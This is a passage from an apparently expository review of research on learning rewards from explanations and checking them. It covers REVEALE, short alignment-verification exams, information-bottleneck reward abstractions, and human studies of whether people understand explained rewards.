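3. The system gives the reward and a number for each feature's influence on it, for example the gradient behind a saliency map.
4. The tester approves or rejects this explanation.
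5. After a rejection, the tester writes out the correct numbers. If that is too hard, the system draws another reward from the posterior, and the tester ranks its explanation against the rejected one.
6. The system updates the posterior and takes the test again, until it passes in every situation the tester chose.

Suppose the car has learned R₂ and the tester asks about a pedestrian with a dog. R₂ correctly gives stopping a reward of 1, but the explanation gives the dog zero influence. The tester rejects this explanation and ranks the one for R₃ higher when the system offers it. This corrects the car's mistake about dogs on their own, even if the tester never thought of that case.

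This works because the gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights, which is the same in every situation. Explaining the reward in one familiar situation therefore also explains it in every unfamiliar one. The explanation covers features absent from the familiar situation too, as long as the sum includes them.

### What a ranking rules out

After a ranking, REVEALE keeps only the rewards whose own explanation is more like the higher-ranked one. If the measure of likeness is the angle between two lists of numbers (cosine similarity), the condition on a linear reward is

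w·(ê₁ − ê₂) > 0

where ê₁ is the higher-ranked explanation and ê₂ the lower-ranked one, both scaled to length 1. Any reward that breaks the condition gets a probability of zero. The others keep their relative probabilities.

Ranking R₃ above R₂ requires the weights on pedestrians and dogs to total more than 1.41 times the weight on the two together. That eliminates R₂ but leaves R₁, which gives dogs no weight, and R₄, which makes the car stop for plastic bags. Ranking R₃ above R₁ requires the dog's weight to be more than 0.41 times the pedestrian's. Ranking R₃ above R₄ limits the weight on harmless objects to 0.22 times the sum of the other two weights. These three rankings are enough to pick R₃ out of the four, although a reward with a small weight on plastic bags would also meet all three conditions.

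Mahmud and colleagues measure reward ambiguity by the volume of weights that remain possible. They show that, to remove x% of it on average, it is enough to rank

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

randomly generated pairs of explanations. Each ranking halves the volume, so one removes 50%, four remove more than 90%, and seven remove more than 99%. The proof assumes that the tester never makes a mistake and judges likeness by the same measure as the system. It also assumes that the explanations point in random directions, which the researchers admit may not hold in practice.

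The formula makes progress look faster than it is. With ten features, removing 99% of the volume is equivalent to shrinking the range of possible weights by only 37% in each direction. Explanations have an advantage over trajectories because they can separate a dog from a pedestrian even when the recordings never do. The formula is not a reason to prefer them, since the halving result comes from earlier work on choices between trajectories and applies equally to random ones.

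A tester who writes out the correct gradient, which lists the reward's weights, removes all ambiguity about the reward, but someone who can do this would have little need for a system that learns it. A saliency map that shows only the size of each feature's influence doesn't show whether it is positive or negative, so even a perfect answer is compatible with up to 2ᵈ rewards for d features, or 16 for the car's four features.

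### Five domains with simulated testers

Mahmud and colleagues tried REVEALE in five small simulated domains. The testers were programs that had the true reward and made no mistakes, and the paper reports no tests with people. In each domain the training data contained a trap like the missing lone dog. The table gives the average true reward that the system earned in new environments, over 60 runs:

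| Domain | Trap in the training data | Ranked trajectories only | With ranked gradients | With ranked saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | Water is always in the same places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | Dogs appear only with people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | Lava never appears | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav (route planning) | Roads with good phone reception have bad accident records | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
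| CoinRush | Coins and enemies always have the same colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Gradients brought the system close to the best possible reward in four domains and closed about two thirds of the gap in route planning. More trajectories would not have had the same effect, because in tests with up to 2,048 trajectories, accuracy stopped improving at 128 for linear rewards and at 1,024 for the neural networks used in the last two domains.

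In DogWalk, saliency maps gave much worse results than no explanations. They marked dogs as important but didn't show whether their effect was positive or negative, so the system couldn't determine whether dogs were a reason to stop.

The size of the benefit also depends on how the researchers set up each domain. In an earlier workshop paper, *REVEALE* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023), the system scored 33.3 out of a possible 35 without explanations in one version of CoinRush, but it scored nothing without them in the later version. The tester also had to supply 64 rankings for the linear rewards, far more than the seven in the formula, and 256 for the neural networks. At 15 seconds each, 256 rankings would take a person more than an hour.

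### What a short exam can certify

REVEALE helps a system that is still learning. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider, Dragan and Niekum study how few questions can establish whether a robot that has finished learning is aligned. They compare the result to a driving test that any robot could take.

In the coffee task, a user who cares equally about uprightness (u) and distance from the laptop (l) gives route Y a reward of 0.75. Suppose there are three other routes:

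| Route | Uprightness, distance from laptop | User's reward | A robot prefers Y if |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.55 | its weight on l is more than 0.33 times its weight on u |
| V | 0.85, 0.3 | 0.575 | its weight on l is more than 0.30 times its weight on u |
| Z | 0.2, 0.95 | 0.575 | its weight on l is less than 3.3 times its weight on u |

A robot with positive weights that prefers Y to X must also prefer Y to V, so a question about V is unnecessary. Asking the robot to choose between X and Y, and then between Z and Y, is enough to verify that it will take the user's favourite route, whatever its exact weights.

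For longer tasks, the researchers write one such condition for each situation s, each best action a and each worse action b:

w′·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

w′ is the robot's list of weights, and Φ is the discounted sum of the features that follow an action if the robot then acts as the user would like. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, removes the conditions that others imply. On a small grid island, with a reward of 50 for the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for water, two questions remained. One checks that the robot ranks reaching the goal above wandering, and the other that it ranks wandering above entering the water.

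The number of questions the tester needs depends on what the robot can answer. If the robot can report its weights, one question is enough. If it can report only the reward of a situation, the tester needs at most one question per feature. If it can only choose between trajectories, the number grows with the logarithm of the precision required. The proof assumes that the robot acts optimally for its own reward, that this reward is a weighted sum of features the robot and tester share, and that the tester knows their own reward.

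Watching a robot's actions can certify it only if we assume it acts optimally. A robot that picks at random between a good and a bad action passes a ten-question test about once in a thousand tries, and no finite number of questions reduces that chance to zero.

Most users can't write down their reward, so the researchers also built exams from a user's choices between simulated drives. With a simulated user, one six-question exam classified every reward in the test set correctly. In a pilot with the researchers' own preferences, the best exam was right 72% of the time on a set of rewards chosen to be roughly half aligned. They had labeled each reward as aligned or not by watching one drive and judging whether it looked reasonable, a method they call unjustified. The 72% is therefore weak evidence of how well the exam would work for anyone else.

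An exam of this kind detects a misaligned robot but doesn't repair it, whereas REVEALE uses a failed test to revise the reward. Brown and colleagues prove that two test environments can certify approximate alignment in every environment with the same situations and the same reward over them, provided the tester can build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it. Mahmud and colleagues' further claim that such an exam can't check performance in new situations is therefore a little too strong.

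A robot can also assess for itself whether it has learned enough, without an examiner. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the robot calculates from its posterior how badly it might be performing, and stops asking for demonstrations when that risk is low enough. This calculation depends on the robot's model of the user, so it can't protect against the errors in that model described earlier.

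Language models don't meet the conditions for a short exam, because nobody has a short list of features that a model and its users share. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can find specific failures and bound how often they occur under the test conditions, but don't measure behaviour outside those conditions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly accepts that alignment may be achievable for narrow tasks, such as keeping a system to a list of approved actions, but denies that this leads to a general guarantee.

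### Choosing the situations

With a linear reward and gradient explanations, the choice of test situation hardly matters, because the same weights appear in all of them. With a neural network it matters a great deal. Let p and d, each between 0 and 1, measure how clearly a pedestrian and a dog are present, and compare two possible rewards for stopping:

| Reward for stopping | Pedestrian with a dog (p = d = 1) | Gradient there | Dog alone (p = 0, d = 1) |
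|---|---|---|---|
| p × d | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (p² + d²) / 2 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0.5 |

In the familiar situation, the two rewards have the same value and the same explanation, so a perfect tester would approve both. But only one of them gives the car a reason to stop for a lone dog. The gradient shows how the reward changes if the pedestrian becomes very slightly less present, while the tester needs to know how it changes when the pedestrian is gone.

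Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that gradients are reliable for linear models and for tiny changes. They also prove that some widely used alternatives, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than guessing at how a flexible model responds when a feature changes. They recommend querying the model directly, many times if necessary. Here, asking for the reward of stopping for a lone dog settles the matter immediately. But someone has to think of asking, and REVEALE was supposed to make that unnecessary. A program could instead try every combination of a few features, though ten yes-or-no features already have 1,024 combinations.

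REVEALE improved the neural networks in route planning and CoinRush, so explanations of familiar situations can help even without a guarantee. Those tests used 256 rankings, all made by programs that could easily read every explanation.

A system can also choose the situations itself. Brown and colleagues tried asking about critical states, where the best action is much better than the average one. This produced many redundant questions, and their number grew with the grid's size even when the reward was no more complicated. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the robot groups similar situations, asks about at least one in each group, and then asks more about the groups where the latest feedback contradicted its predictions. It also chooses which kind of feedback to request, based on how informative each kind has been, how much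 effort it takes and how likely the person is to give it. The method needed less feedback in simulation, where every answer was correct.

### Whether the tester would notice

Mahmud and colleagues assume that the tester can reason about rewards, for instance by identifying a feature that makes a situation bad. They argue that this is easier than foreseeing every situation missing from the data. This seems right, since noticing that dogs have no influence on the learned reward is easier than imagining a dog that has slipped its lead. However, people may still lack the skill to reason about rewards in this way.

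The closest test of this with people used image classifiers. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on planted shortcuts, such as a tag or a blurred background. They asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before.

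People who saw only the predictions of a faulty classifier gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw one of three kinds of explanation, but had no warning about shortcuts, gave it a median of 3, so the explanations raised some doubt without leading people to reject it. Among people whom the researchers had warned, only those who saw the importance of named concepts rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. This result is encouraging for REVEALE, because its list of features is most like that display, but those participants knew what kind of fault to look for. In separate measurements, heat maps also highlighted planted shortcuts that a classifier wasn't using, so a tester who trusted such a map could reject a good reward.

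The fault in the dog example may be hard to spot, because the reward for stopping is correct and the error is an omission from the reasons. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people checking a language model's reasoning were less likely to notice errors when they agreed with its verdict, and that omissions were the hardest errors to detect. REVEALE at least prints a zero next to the word "dog", whereas a paragraph of reasoning would leave the dog out. But the zero appears only if the dog is on the list of features. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also reports that people were worse at detecting a language model's wrong answers when they found its explanations helpful.

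### After a wrong approval

Suppose the tester sees that the car gets the right reward for stopping, overlooks the zero, and approves the explanation for R₂. REVEALE stores an approved explanation as if the tester had written it, and every candidate must then reproduce it exactly. For a linear reward with gradient explanations, this fixes the relative size of all the weights. The probabilities of R₁, R₃ and R₄ drop to zero, and no later evidence can raise them because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it.

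The tester may not get another chance to notice the mistake, because the other test situations show the same list of weights. If they approve those as well, the procedure ends and the car drives with R₂. If they spot the mistake in the second situation and rank R₃ above R₂, no reward can satisfy both that ranking and their earlier approval. The published algorithm has no step for withdrawing an approval.

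The workshop paper by Mahmud and colleagues also introduces a softer version, because exact conditions are impractical for neural networks. An approval multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(λ × similarity), where λ sets how much explanations count compared with trajectories. The explanations for R₂ and R₃ have a similarity of zero, so wrongly approving R₂ favours it over R₃ by a factor of e^λ, or about 2.7 if λ is 1. Later ranking R₃ above R₂ cancels this mistake, because it favours R₃ by the same factor.

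Results from image classification also suggest that learning from explanations doesn't have to be so fragile. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) compared several methods that learn from corrections to a classifier's explanations. Most tolerated arbitrary corrections, though one appeared to end up guessing.

The format of a question can make a person approve an unsafe action. In one format that Anand and Saisubramanian use, the person picks the safer of two actions and the robot labels it acceptable. If both are unsafe, the person has to pick one at random, and the robot learns that breaking a vase, for example, is acceptable. Letting the person reject both actions would prevent this.

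A system could also treat an approval as imperfect evidence, as the noisily rational model does with choices. If a tester approves 95% of correct explanations and 30% of wrong ones, a single approval should raise the probability that the explanation is correct from 50% to 76%. Asking the same person about more situations would add little when the reward is linear, because they would see the same weights and probably overlook the dog again. A second tester would be more likely to notice it.

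## Experiments on whether people understand an explained reward

A tester can object to a zero next to the word "dog" only if they understand what the zero means. Several experiments have measured this understanding by explaining a fixed reward to people and then asking them questions about it. Participants had to show that they knew what the reward was, but didn't have to judge whether it was good.

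### Ranking features and demonstrating the task

Researchers have to infer what a person believes about a reward from the person's answers. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, do this with two measures. The first is feature ranking. Participants put the features in order of weight, and the researchers split this order into pairs and compare it with the true order:

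feature ranking = pairwise orderings found in both lists / pairwise orderings found in either list

If the true order is A, B, C, the correct orderings are A over B, A over C, and B over C. A participant who answers A, C, B gets the first two right but puts C over B. The two lists share two orderings out of four distinct ones in total, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Each mistake counts heavily because it reduces the numerator and increases the denominator. Someone who ordered three features at random would score 0.4 on average.

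The second measure is best demonstration. Participants show what they think is the best way to do the task, and the researchers score the result with the explained reward R:

best demonstration = 1 − [R(best possible) − R(shown)] / [R(best possible) − R(worst possible)]

The numerator is the participant's regret, and the denominator rescales it so that the best possible behaviour scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

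The two measures can give completely different results. Suppose the coffee robot has learned weights of 0.6 on uprightness and 0.4 on distance from the laptop, and can choose among three of the earlier routes. Route Y then earns a reward of 0.74, X earns 0.62 and Z earns 0.50.

| Weights the participant believes in | Feature ranking | Route they demonstrate | Best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
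| Uprightness 0.9, laptop 0.1 | 1 | X | 1 − 0.12/0.24 = 0.5 |
| Uprightness 0.45, laptop 0.55 | 0 | Y | 1 |

The first participant knows which feature matters more, but not by how much, and would wrongly expect the robot to pass close to the laptop. The second ranks the features in the wrong order but still predicts the robot's route correctly.

In the thesis on transparent value alignment, Sanneman proposed four measures of how well a person's reward matches a system's, and validated them in an experiment with people. Sanneman then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities behind scores that rise and fall together. Sanneman found two, and the distinction between feature alignment and policy alignment comes from them. The scores based on behaviour were less closely tied to their underlying quantity than the scores based on features were to theirs.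 Sanneman and colleagues think this is because people must also turn the reward into a plan. Someone who understood the reward may therefore give a poor demonstration because they planned badly.

### How much of the reward to show

Sanneman and Shah followed their 2021 proposal with *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), which tested a broad range of explanations on people. Rewards with more features led to a higher workload and poorer understanding. Telling people the reward directly worked well however many features it had, though giving them all or nearly all of it raised their workload. Abstraction, which combines several features into a broader concept, was the next best approach for understanding. For the more complex rewards, abstractions also came with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

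These results don't support their earlier expectation that showing behaviour would work better for complex tasks, since the two most successful approaches both describe the reward itself. The choice of measure may have contributed. If people are given a list of the weights and then have to rank them, they can copy the answer without thinking about what the robot would do.

The experiments in Sanneman's thesis also varied how many tasks people had to do at once when they received the explanation, and how many agents shared the work. Across the experiments, complete and direct information increased people's workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but they had to suit the domain, the situation and the user. People gave better ratings to scenarios with more agents, and Sanneman suggests that many agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few with complicated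 ones. For example, one office robot that carries coffee and another that clears desks might be easier to interpret than one robot that does both. However, this evidence comes from people's ratings, and people can like a display without understanding it.

A designer who wants to use abstractions has to decide what to combine. Sanneman and colleagues automated this step with the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what is useful for a prediction. Let X be a situation, Y its reward, and Z the group that the explanation puts it in. The method looks for the grouping that maximizes

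I(Y; Z) − β·I(X; Z)

Here I is mutual information, which the earlier robot used to choose its questions. The first term measures how much a group reveals about the reward. The second, called complexity, measures how much detail about the situation the grouping preserves. β (unrelated to the rationality parameter) is a penalty on detail, so a larger β produces fewer and broader groups.

The researchers also measured distortion, which is the average squared error when someone guesses the reward of a situation from its group. Suppose a desk has four equally large zones with rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1, and the explanation gives the average reward of each group:

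| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four zones together | 0 bits | 0.82 |
| 1 with 0.8, and −0.8 with −1 | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| 1 with −0.8, and 0.8 with −1 | 1 bit | 0.81 |
| Each zone separate | 2 bits | 0 |

The second and third groupings each have half the detail of the full map. The second is almost as accurate as the full map, but the third is nearly useless. Both have the same mutual information with the reward, 1 bit, because each narrows four possible rewards down to two. Their distortion differs because it depends on how far apart the rewards are.

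Sanneman and colleagues predicted that people would understand less as distortion rose and report a higher workload as complexity rose. To vary the two separately, they included bad groupings like the third one above, such as dividing a grid into vertical strips when the reward depended on distance from one square.

They tested the predictions in two domains. In the first, people looked for the most rewarding short path across a five-by-five grid whose squares were worth between −1 and 1. In one version, called the Manhattan grid, the reward fell steadily with distance from the best square, and in the other it was random. In the second domain, people collected coloured samples along a path. The reward of each of 122 colours depended on how much blue it contained, rising smoothly with the amount of blue in one version and jumping up and down in the other. The explanations were heat maps with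 one to eight groups. Fifty-one people did the grid tasks and 47 did the colour tasks. The researchers excluded six people from the grid tasks and two from the colour tasks for failed attention checks or missing answers. With 15 explanations for each reward, this left about three people per explanation.

The table gives rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two variables were unrelated.

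| Reward | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Colours, smooth reward | −0.47 | No clear link | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Colours, jumping reward | −0.40 | No clear link | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

The predicted link between workload and complexity was clear in only one of the four cases. It became clear in both domains once the researchers pooled each domain's data and allowed for some people reporting higher workloads than others. In the grids, workload started at about 80 points and rose by 34 for each bit, so an explanation with four equal groups (two bits) would nearly double it. The researchers also suspect that very coarse explanations might be harder to interpret, in which case workload would be higher for both very coarse and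 very complex explanations.

The link between distortion and best demonstration was not statistically significant in the colour domain, even after pooling (p = 0.12). Some people found the best path by luck when the explanation was useless. People also had to look up each colour on one chart and then plan on another, whereas in the grid domain the heat map covered the squares they were planning to cross. How a designer draws an abstraction may therefore matter as much as how accurate it is.

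The feature-ranking scores are puzzlingly low. The fitted average for an explanation with no distortion was 0.35 in the grids and 0.34 for the colours, but under the formula above, someone who ordered five regions at random would average 0.36. The participants can't have been guessing, because their fitted best-demonstration score in the grids was nearly perfect with no distortion. The low scores might come from how the researchers counted ties, since a heat map that puts two regions in the same group gives people no reason to rank one above the other. If so, the correlation of −0.97 partly measures what the heat maps contained rather than what people learned from them.

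Low distortion also doesn't guarantee that an explanation shows what the user needs to check. Suppose a desk is divided into 100 squares, all worth 0.5 except for one beside the laptop, which is worth −1. Putting them all in one group gives a distortion of only 0.02, but the resulting map doesn't show that the square beside the laptop is different.

### Choosing which behaviour to show

A user who watches a robot instead of reading its reward weights has to infer the reward from its behavior, as inverse reinforcement learning does. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held et al., 2017) studies which examples make this easiest. Many examples reveal little about the reward. A self-driving car on an empty road stays in its lane at the speed limit whether it is cautious or aggressive, so a passenger learns more from watching it merge in traffic.

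Their simulated car had a reward made up of five weighted features, such as distance to the other car and distance from its goal, and wasn't especially cautious. It could choose examples from 21,216 highway situations. At each step it picked the one that most raised

P(w* | examples shown so far)

where w* is the car's true list of weights and P is the probability that a viewer would give it. To calculate this, the car needs a model of how viewers learn. An ideal viewer would rule out every list of weights under which the behaviour on show was not the best possible. For this viewer a single example was enough, because every other list the researchers considered would have produced a slightly different drive.

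People can't see such small differences, so the researchers also tried models in which a viewer keeps any weights whose best drive is close enough to the one on show:

keep w if d(best drive under w, drive shown) ≤ τ

The distance d was the difference in reward, the average physical gap between the two paths, or a measure of whether the two drives used the same strategy, such as merging in front of the other car. In another version, a larger d made weights less likely, in proportion to exp(−λd), instead of ruling them out.

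After watching the examples, online participants saw six new situations. In each, they picked the car's likely drive from four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, with the rating counted as negative if they were wrong. The main experiment recruited 191 people, and 161 passed an attention check. People scored best when taught with the model that used the physical gap and ruled weights out. They did better than those who saw the single example meant for an ideal viewer (p = 0.025), but people taught with most of the other approximate models did little better than that group. Because the researchers picked the best of five models after seeing the scores, the p-value overstates the evidence.

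The winning examples didn't clearly beat eight randomly chosen situations, which the researchers showed to another group with 28 usable participants (p = 0.23). The single example seemed to do worse than the random ones. An ideal program would have learned the reward perfectly from that one example, so explanations that work on programs may not work on people. The number of examples had almost no correlation with people's scores (r = 0.03).

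The variety of examples mattered much more. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged in front. They did worse on situations where it merged behind than people who had seen no merging at all. Across the groups, scores correlated strongly (r = 0.83) with a count that added points for examples of the strategy being tested and subtracted points when people had seen only examples of its opposite.

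Huang and colleagues then tested sets of examples that showed every strategy the car uses, with 53 more usable participants. Examples chosen by the winning model to cover every strategy did better than the original random situations (p = 0.049, before correction for multiple comparisons). Random examples that covered every strategy were not clearly better than the original ones (p = 0.16). Huang and colleagues conclude that viewers probably don't rely only on inferring a reward. Viewers may copy the behaviour they have seen, or decide which strategy the car will use before thinking about the details.

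This is a serious problem for rollouts. A user who sees the coffee robot go round the laptop three times may conclude that it always does, even though it would cut past the laptop if the detour meant tilting the cup too far. A fourth similar clip would make the user more confident in the wrong conclusion, so they need to see a case where the robot doesn't take the detour.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

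Explanations can also appear next to the behaviour they explain. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people with no training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controlled a tank and, at each decision, chose one of four objects to attack. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged.

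One group saw saliency maps of the agent's predictions. Another saw reward bars, which split the agent's prediction for each action into six types:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Each Q is the total future reward of one type, such as points for destroying enemy forts, that the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s. The bars combine the scoring rules with the agent's expectations about the rest of the game, so they don't show the reward function alone. A tall bar may mean that something is worth a lot of points or only that the agent expects it to happen often. A third group saw both displays, and a control group saw neither.

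At each of 14 decisions, people predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Those who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

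The explanations did not generally improve people's predictions. Accuracy depended mostly on the decision, and no group improved during the session. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind, every group did no better than guessing. On three decisions, people with both displays did worst and people with neither did best. In one of these, the simple prediction that the agent would attack the weakest enemy was correct, but some people with both displays decided against it because they were trying to account for everything they had seen.

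People with both displays also took more extra time than the extra time for maps plus the extra time for bars. They ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The two displays were apparently hard to use together as well as slow to read.

Still, the bars did reveal a fault. During training, the agent occasionally made random moves, some of which hit its own allies, and it still predicted these losses after the random moves had stopped. Its bars showed large penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking an enemy. This was hard to see from its choices, since it never seemed to attack an ally if it had another option. Eight people pointed out the fault, all of whom had seen the bars. They were only about one in eight of those who saw the bars, but nobody had told them to look for a fault.

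### Reading a reward and writing one

A user who can read a learned reward might also be able to write one. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested both skills, mostly with people who had never taken an AI course. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at its destination". A reward was a table of points, for example 50 for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. The tasks involved a robot moving a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions.

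In the reading test, people saw a goal or a reward and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. In the writing test, they saw a behaviour and wrote a goal or a reward that would produce it.

| Test | People | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 15 | 93% | 91% |
| Writing | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Writing, with videos that marked facts becoming false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
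| Writing, with points for facts but not actions (suitcase task only) | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The researchers had expected people to do better with goals than with rewards. In the main writing test, many people instead listed intermediate steps, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", which was no longer true once the robot had put it down. These steps fit more naturally into a reward, which can give points for them. When the videos made clear which facts had become false, people did about equally well with goals and rewards.

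People had a much higher success rate at reading rewards (91%) than at writing them (47%), which supports having the system write the reward and the user check it. Guessing makes reading look somewhat easier than it is, because a guess among three videos would be right a third of the time, while a guess at a whole table of points would rarely be right. But guessing can't account for a gap this large. In the main writing test, people took longer over rewards than over goals (149 seconds against 82) and found them more mentally demanding (12.7 against 9.4 on a scale from 0 to 20). In the reading test, the differences between rewards and goals in time and mental demand were small enough to be due to chance, though most people said that rewards were harder.

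A possible compromise is to let people read rewards but state their wishes as goals, the format they overwhelmingly preferred. The system would then have to infer the weights from the goals. But the goals only list facts that should be true at the end, so users can't use them to say how much tilt they would accept to protect the laptop.

### From small grids to larger rewards

The high score for reading, in particular, may not hold up outside the laboratory. Rani and colleagues chose tasks in which people could easily go through every fact and nothing happened by chance. Someone who knows that "exit while holding the suitcase" earns 50 points can work out the rest in their head. A household robot's reward might depend on dozens of features, and the results of its actions would be less certain. Putting five features in order means getting ten pairs right, but for the 46 features in Wehner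 and colleagues' network, it means getting 1,035 right. In their 2022 experiments, Sanneman and Shah found that understanding fell as the number of features grew.

The rewards were also unusually clean, since in most of these experiments the researchers had written the reward and its features had obvious meanings. Learned rewards often contain noise and shortcuts. An abstraction could hide the noise and make such a reward look more sensible than it is. Sanneman and colleagues consider simplified explanations of language models' reward functions a promising direction, but an average over many kinds of answer could hide a rare fault, just as the map of the desk hides the laptop.

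The findings about what goes wrong are more likely to apply to harder tasks. If two displays overwhelmed people in a game with four choices, they would probably overwhelm people in a harder one. A larger task also has more strategies, so a handful of clips is more likely to leave one out. The trade-off between detail and workload should become steeper, because there is more to show and people's attention stays the same. But it's unclear how large these effects would be, and Anderson and colleagues warn that results from their simplified game might not apply even to commercial strategy games.

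Participants also had no preferences of their own at stake. They could accept whatever values the heat map showed, whereas a user worried about an expensive laptop may assume that the robot's reward reflects that concern and skim the explanation. The reward also stayed the same while participants studied it, but a user who is still teaching the robot has to understand an estimate that may change with every answer.

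## An experiment in which the system learned and explained at once

Yuan and colleagues designed a scout game in which the system learned from users' answers, so the estimate of the reward that users had to understand kept changing. Three robot scouts crossed an unknown map while working out what a human commander wanted, and in two of the game's three versions they also explained their plans. The researchers could therefore track, within a single game, how close the scouts' estimate came to the commander's reward and how well the commander could tell what the scouts had learned.

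### The game

The map is a grid of 20 by 20 tiles, with a base in one corner and a destination in the opposite corner. A tile's contents stay hidden until a scout comes close. On the way, the scouts can save time, investigate devices that may be bombs, explore more of the map, or collect gold bricks. These goals can conflict. For example, a detour for gold takes time.

Only the commander knew how much each goal counted. At the start, the game assigned each commander one of seven lists of weights, shown as percentages that add up to 100. Four lists had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one gave weight to every goal except gold. The scouts began with a weight of 25% for each goal.

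In each round, each of the three scouts proposes a route, which the commander accepts or rejects. A scout follows an accepted route as far as the map allows. After a rejection, it makes a new plan from the updated weights and sets off without asking again, so the commander can't steer it by rejecting routes until it proposes the right one. A game took about 16 rounds.

The scouts always propose the routes that look best under their current estimate. Proposing the routes they were least sure about would let them learn the most from each answer, but Yuan and colleagues feared that this would make the scouts look unreliable and hide what they had learned. With the best-looking routes, a commander who cares about bombs can see that something is wrong if all three routes ignore them.

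### What an answer means literally

The scouts first treat an answer as a judgement of the route. They use the noisily rational model with two options, a team plan that includes route i and one that leaves it out:

P(accept route i) = exp(β₁θ·f(i)) / [exp(β₁θ·f(i)) + exp(β₁θ·f(not i))]

Here θ is the list of four weights, f(i) measures how much of each goal the team achieves with the route, and f(not i) how much it achieves without it. The scouts don't keep a probability for every possible list of weights. They keep one list and shift it after each round in the direction that makes the commander's answers more probable:

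θ ← θ + ηg, with g = β₁ Σ (mᵢ − pᵢ)(f(i) − f(not i))

The sum runs over the three routes. Here mᵢ is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, pᵢ is the probability of acceptance the scouts had calculated, and η sets the size of the step. If necessary, the scouts then adjust the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1. A single list of weights is enough for choosing routes, because only the average weights matter when the reward is a weighted sum. But the list doesn't record how sure the scouts are, so they couldn't have named the goals they were uncertain about, the way Merker and colleagues' robot does.

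For example, suppose a single scout proposes to head straight for the destination. Compared with the alternatives, this route gains 1 on time, loses 1 on bombs and changes nothing else. If every goal has a weight of 25%, the gain and the loss cancel, so the scout estimates a 0.5 probability that the user will accept. If β₁ is 1 and η is 0.1, a rejection lowers the weight on time to 20% and raises the weight on bombs to 30%.

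### What it adds if the user is teaching

A commander who knows that the scouts are learning may choose answers for their effect on the scouts, like the human in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip example. A system that expects this can learn more from each answer. Yuan and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation. Someone who says they like warm coffee implies that they don't like it hot, because otherwise they would have said "hot".

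The scouts therefore also assume that the commander knows how the literal rule works, and tends to pick the combination of answers that will bring their weights closest to the true ones, θ*:

q(m) = exp(−β₂‖θ + ηg(m) − θ*‖²) / Σ exp(−β₂‖θ + ηg(m′) − θ*‖²)

The expression inside the bars is the gap that would remain after the combination m, and the sum runs over all eight combinations m′ that the commander could have sent. Making the actual combination more probable under this model as well gives the full rule:

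θ ← θ + ηg(m) + 2β₂η²[g(m) − average of g(m′) under q]

The last term compares the answers the commander gave with those the commander could have given. Calculating it requires knowing θ*, which the scouts are trying to learn, so they use the result of the literal step in its place.

In the example, an acceptance would have moved the weights to 30% on time and 20% on bombs. The commander chose the answer that moved them the opposite way. With β₂ at 5, the scouts respond to that choice by moving the weights almost as far again, to about 15% on time and 35% on bombs.

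This extra step can make the scouts' weights less accurate if the commander isn't teaching. Suppose the weights are already correct, at 60% for time and 10% for bombs, and the commander gives honest but noisy answers to the same proposal, accepting it 62% of the time. The literal steps cancel out on average, because the rarer rejections move the weights further. The teaching steps don't cancel, because they are the same size for both answers, and they raise the weight on time by about one percentage point per answer on average.

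### Whether people teach as the rule assumes

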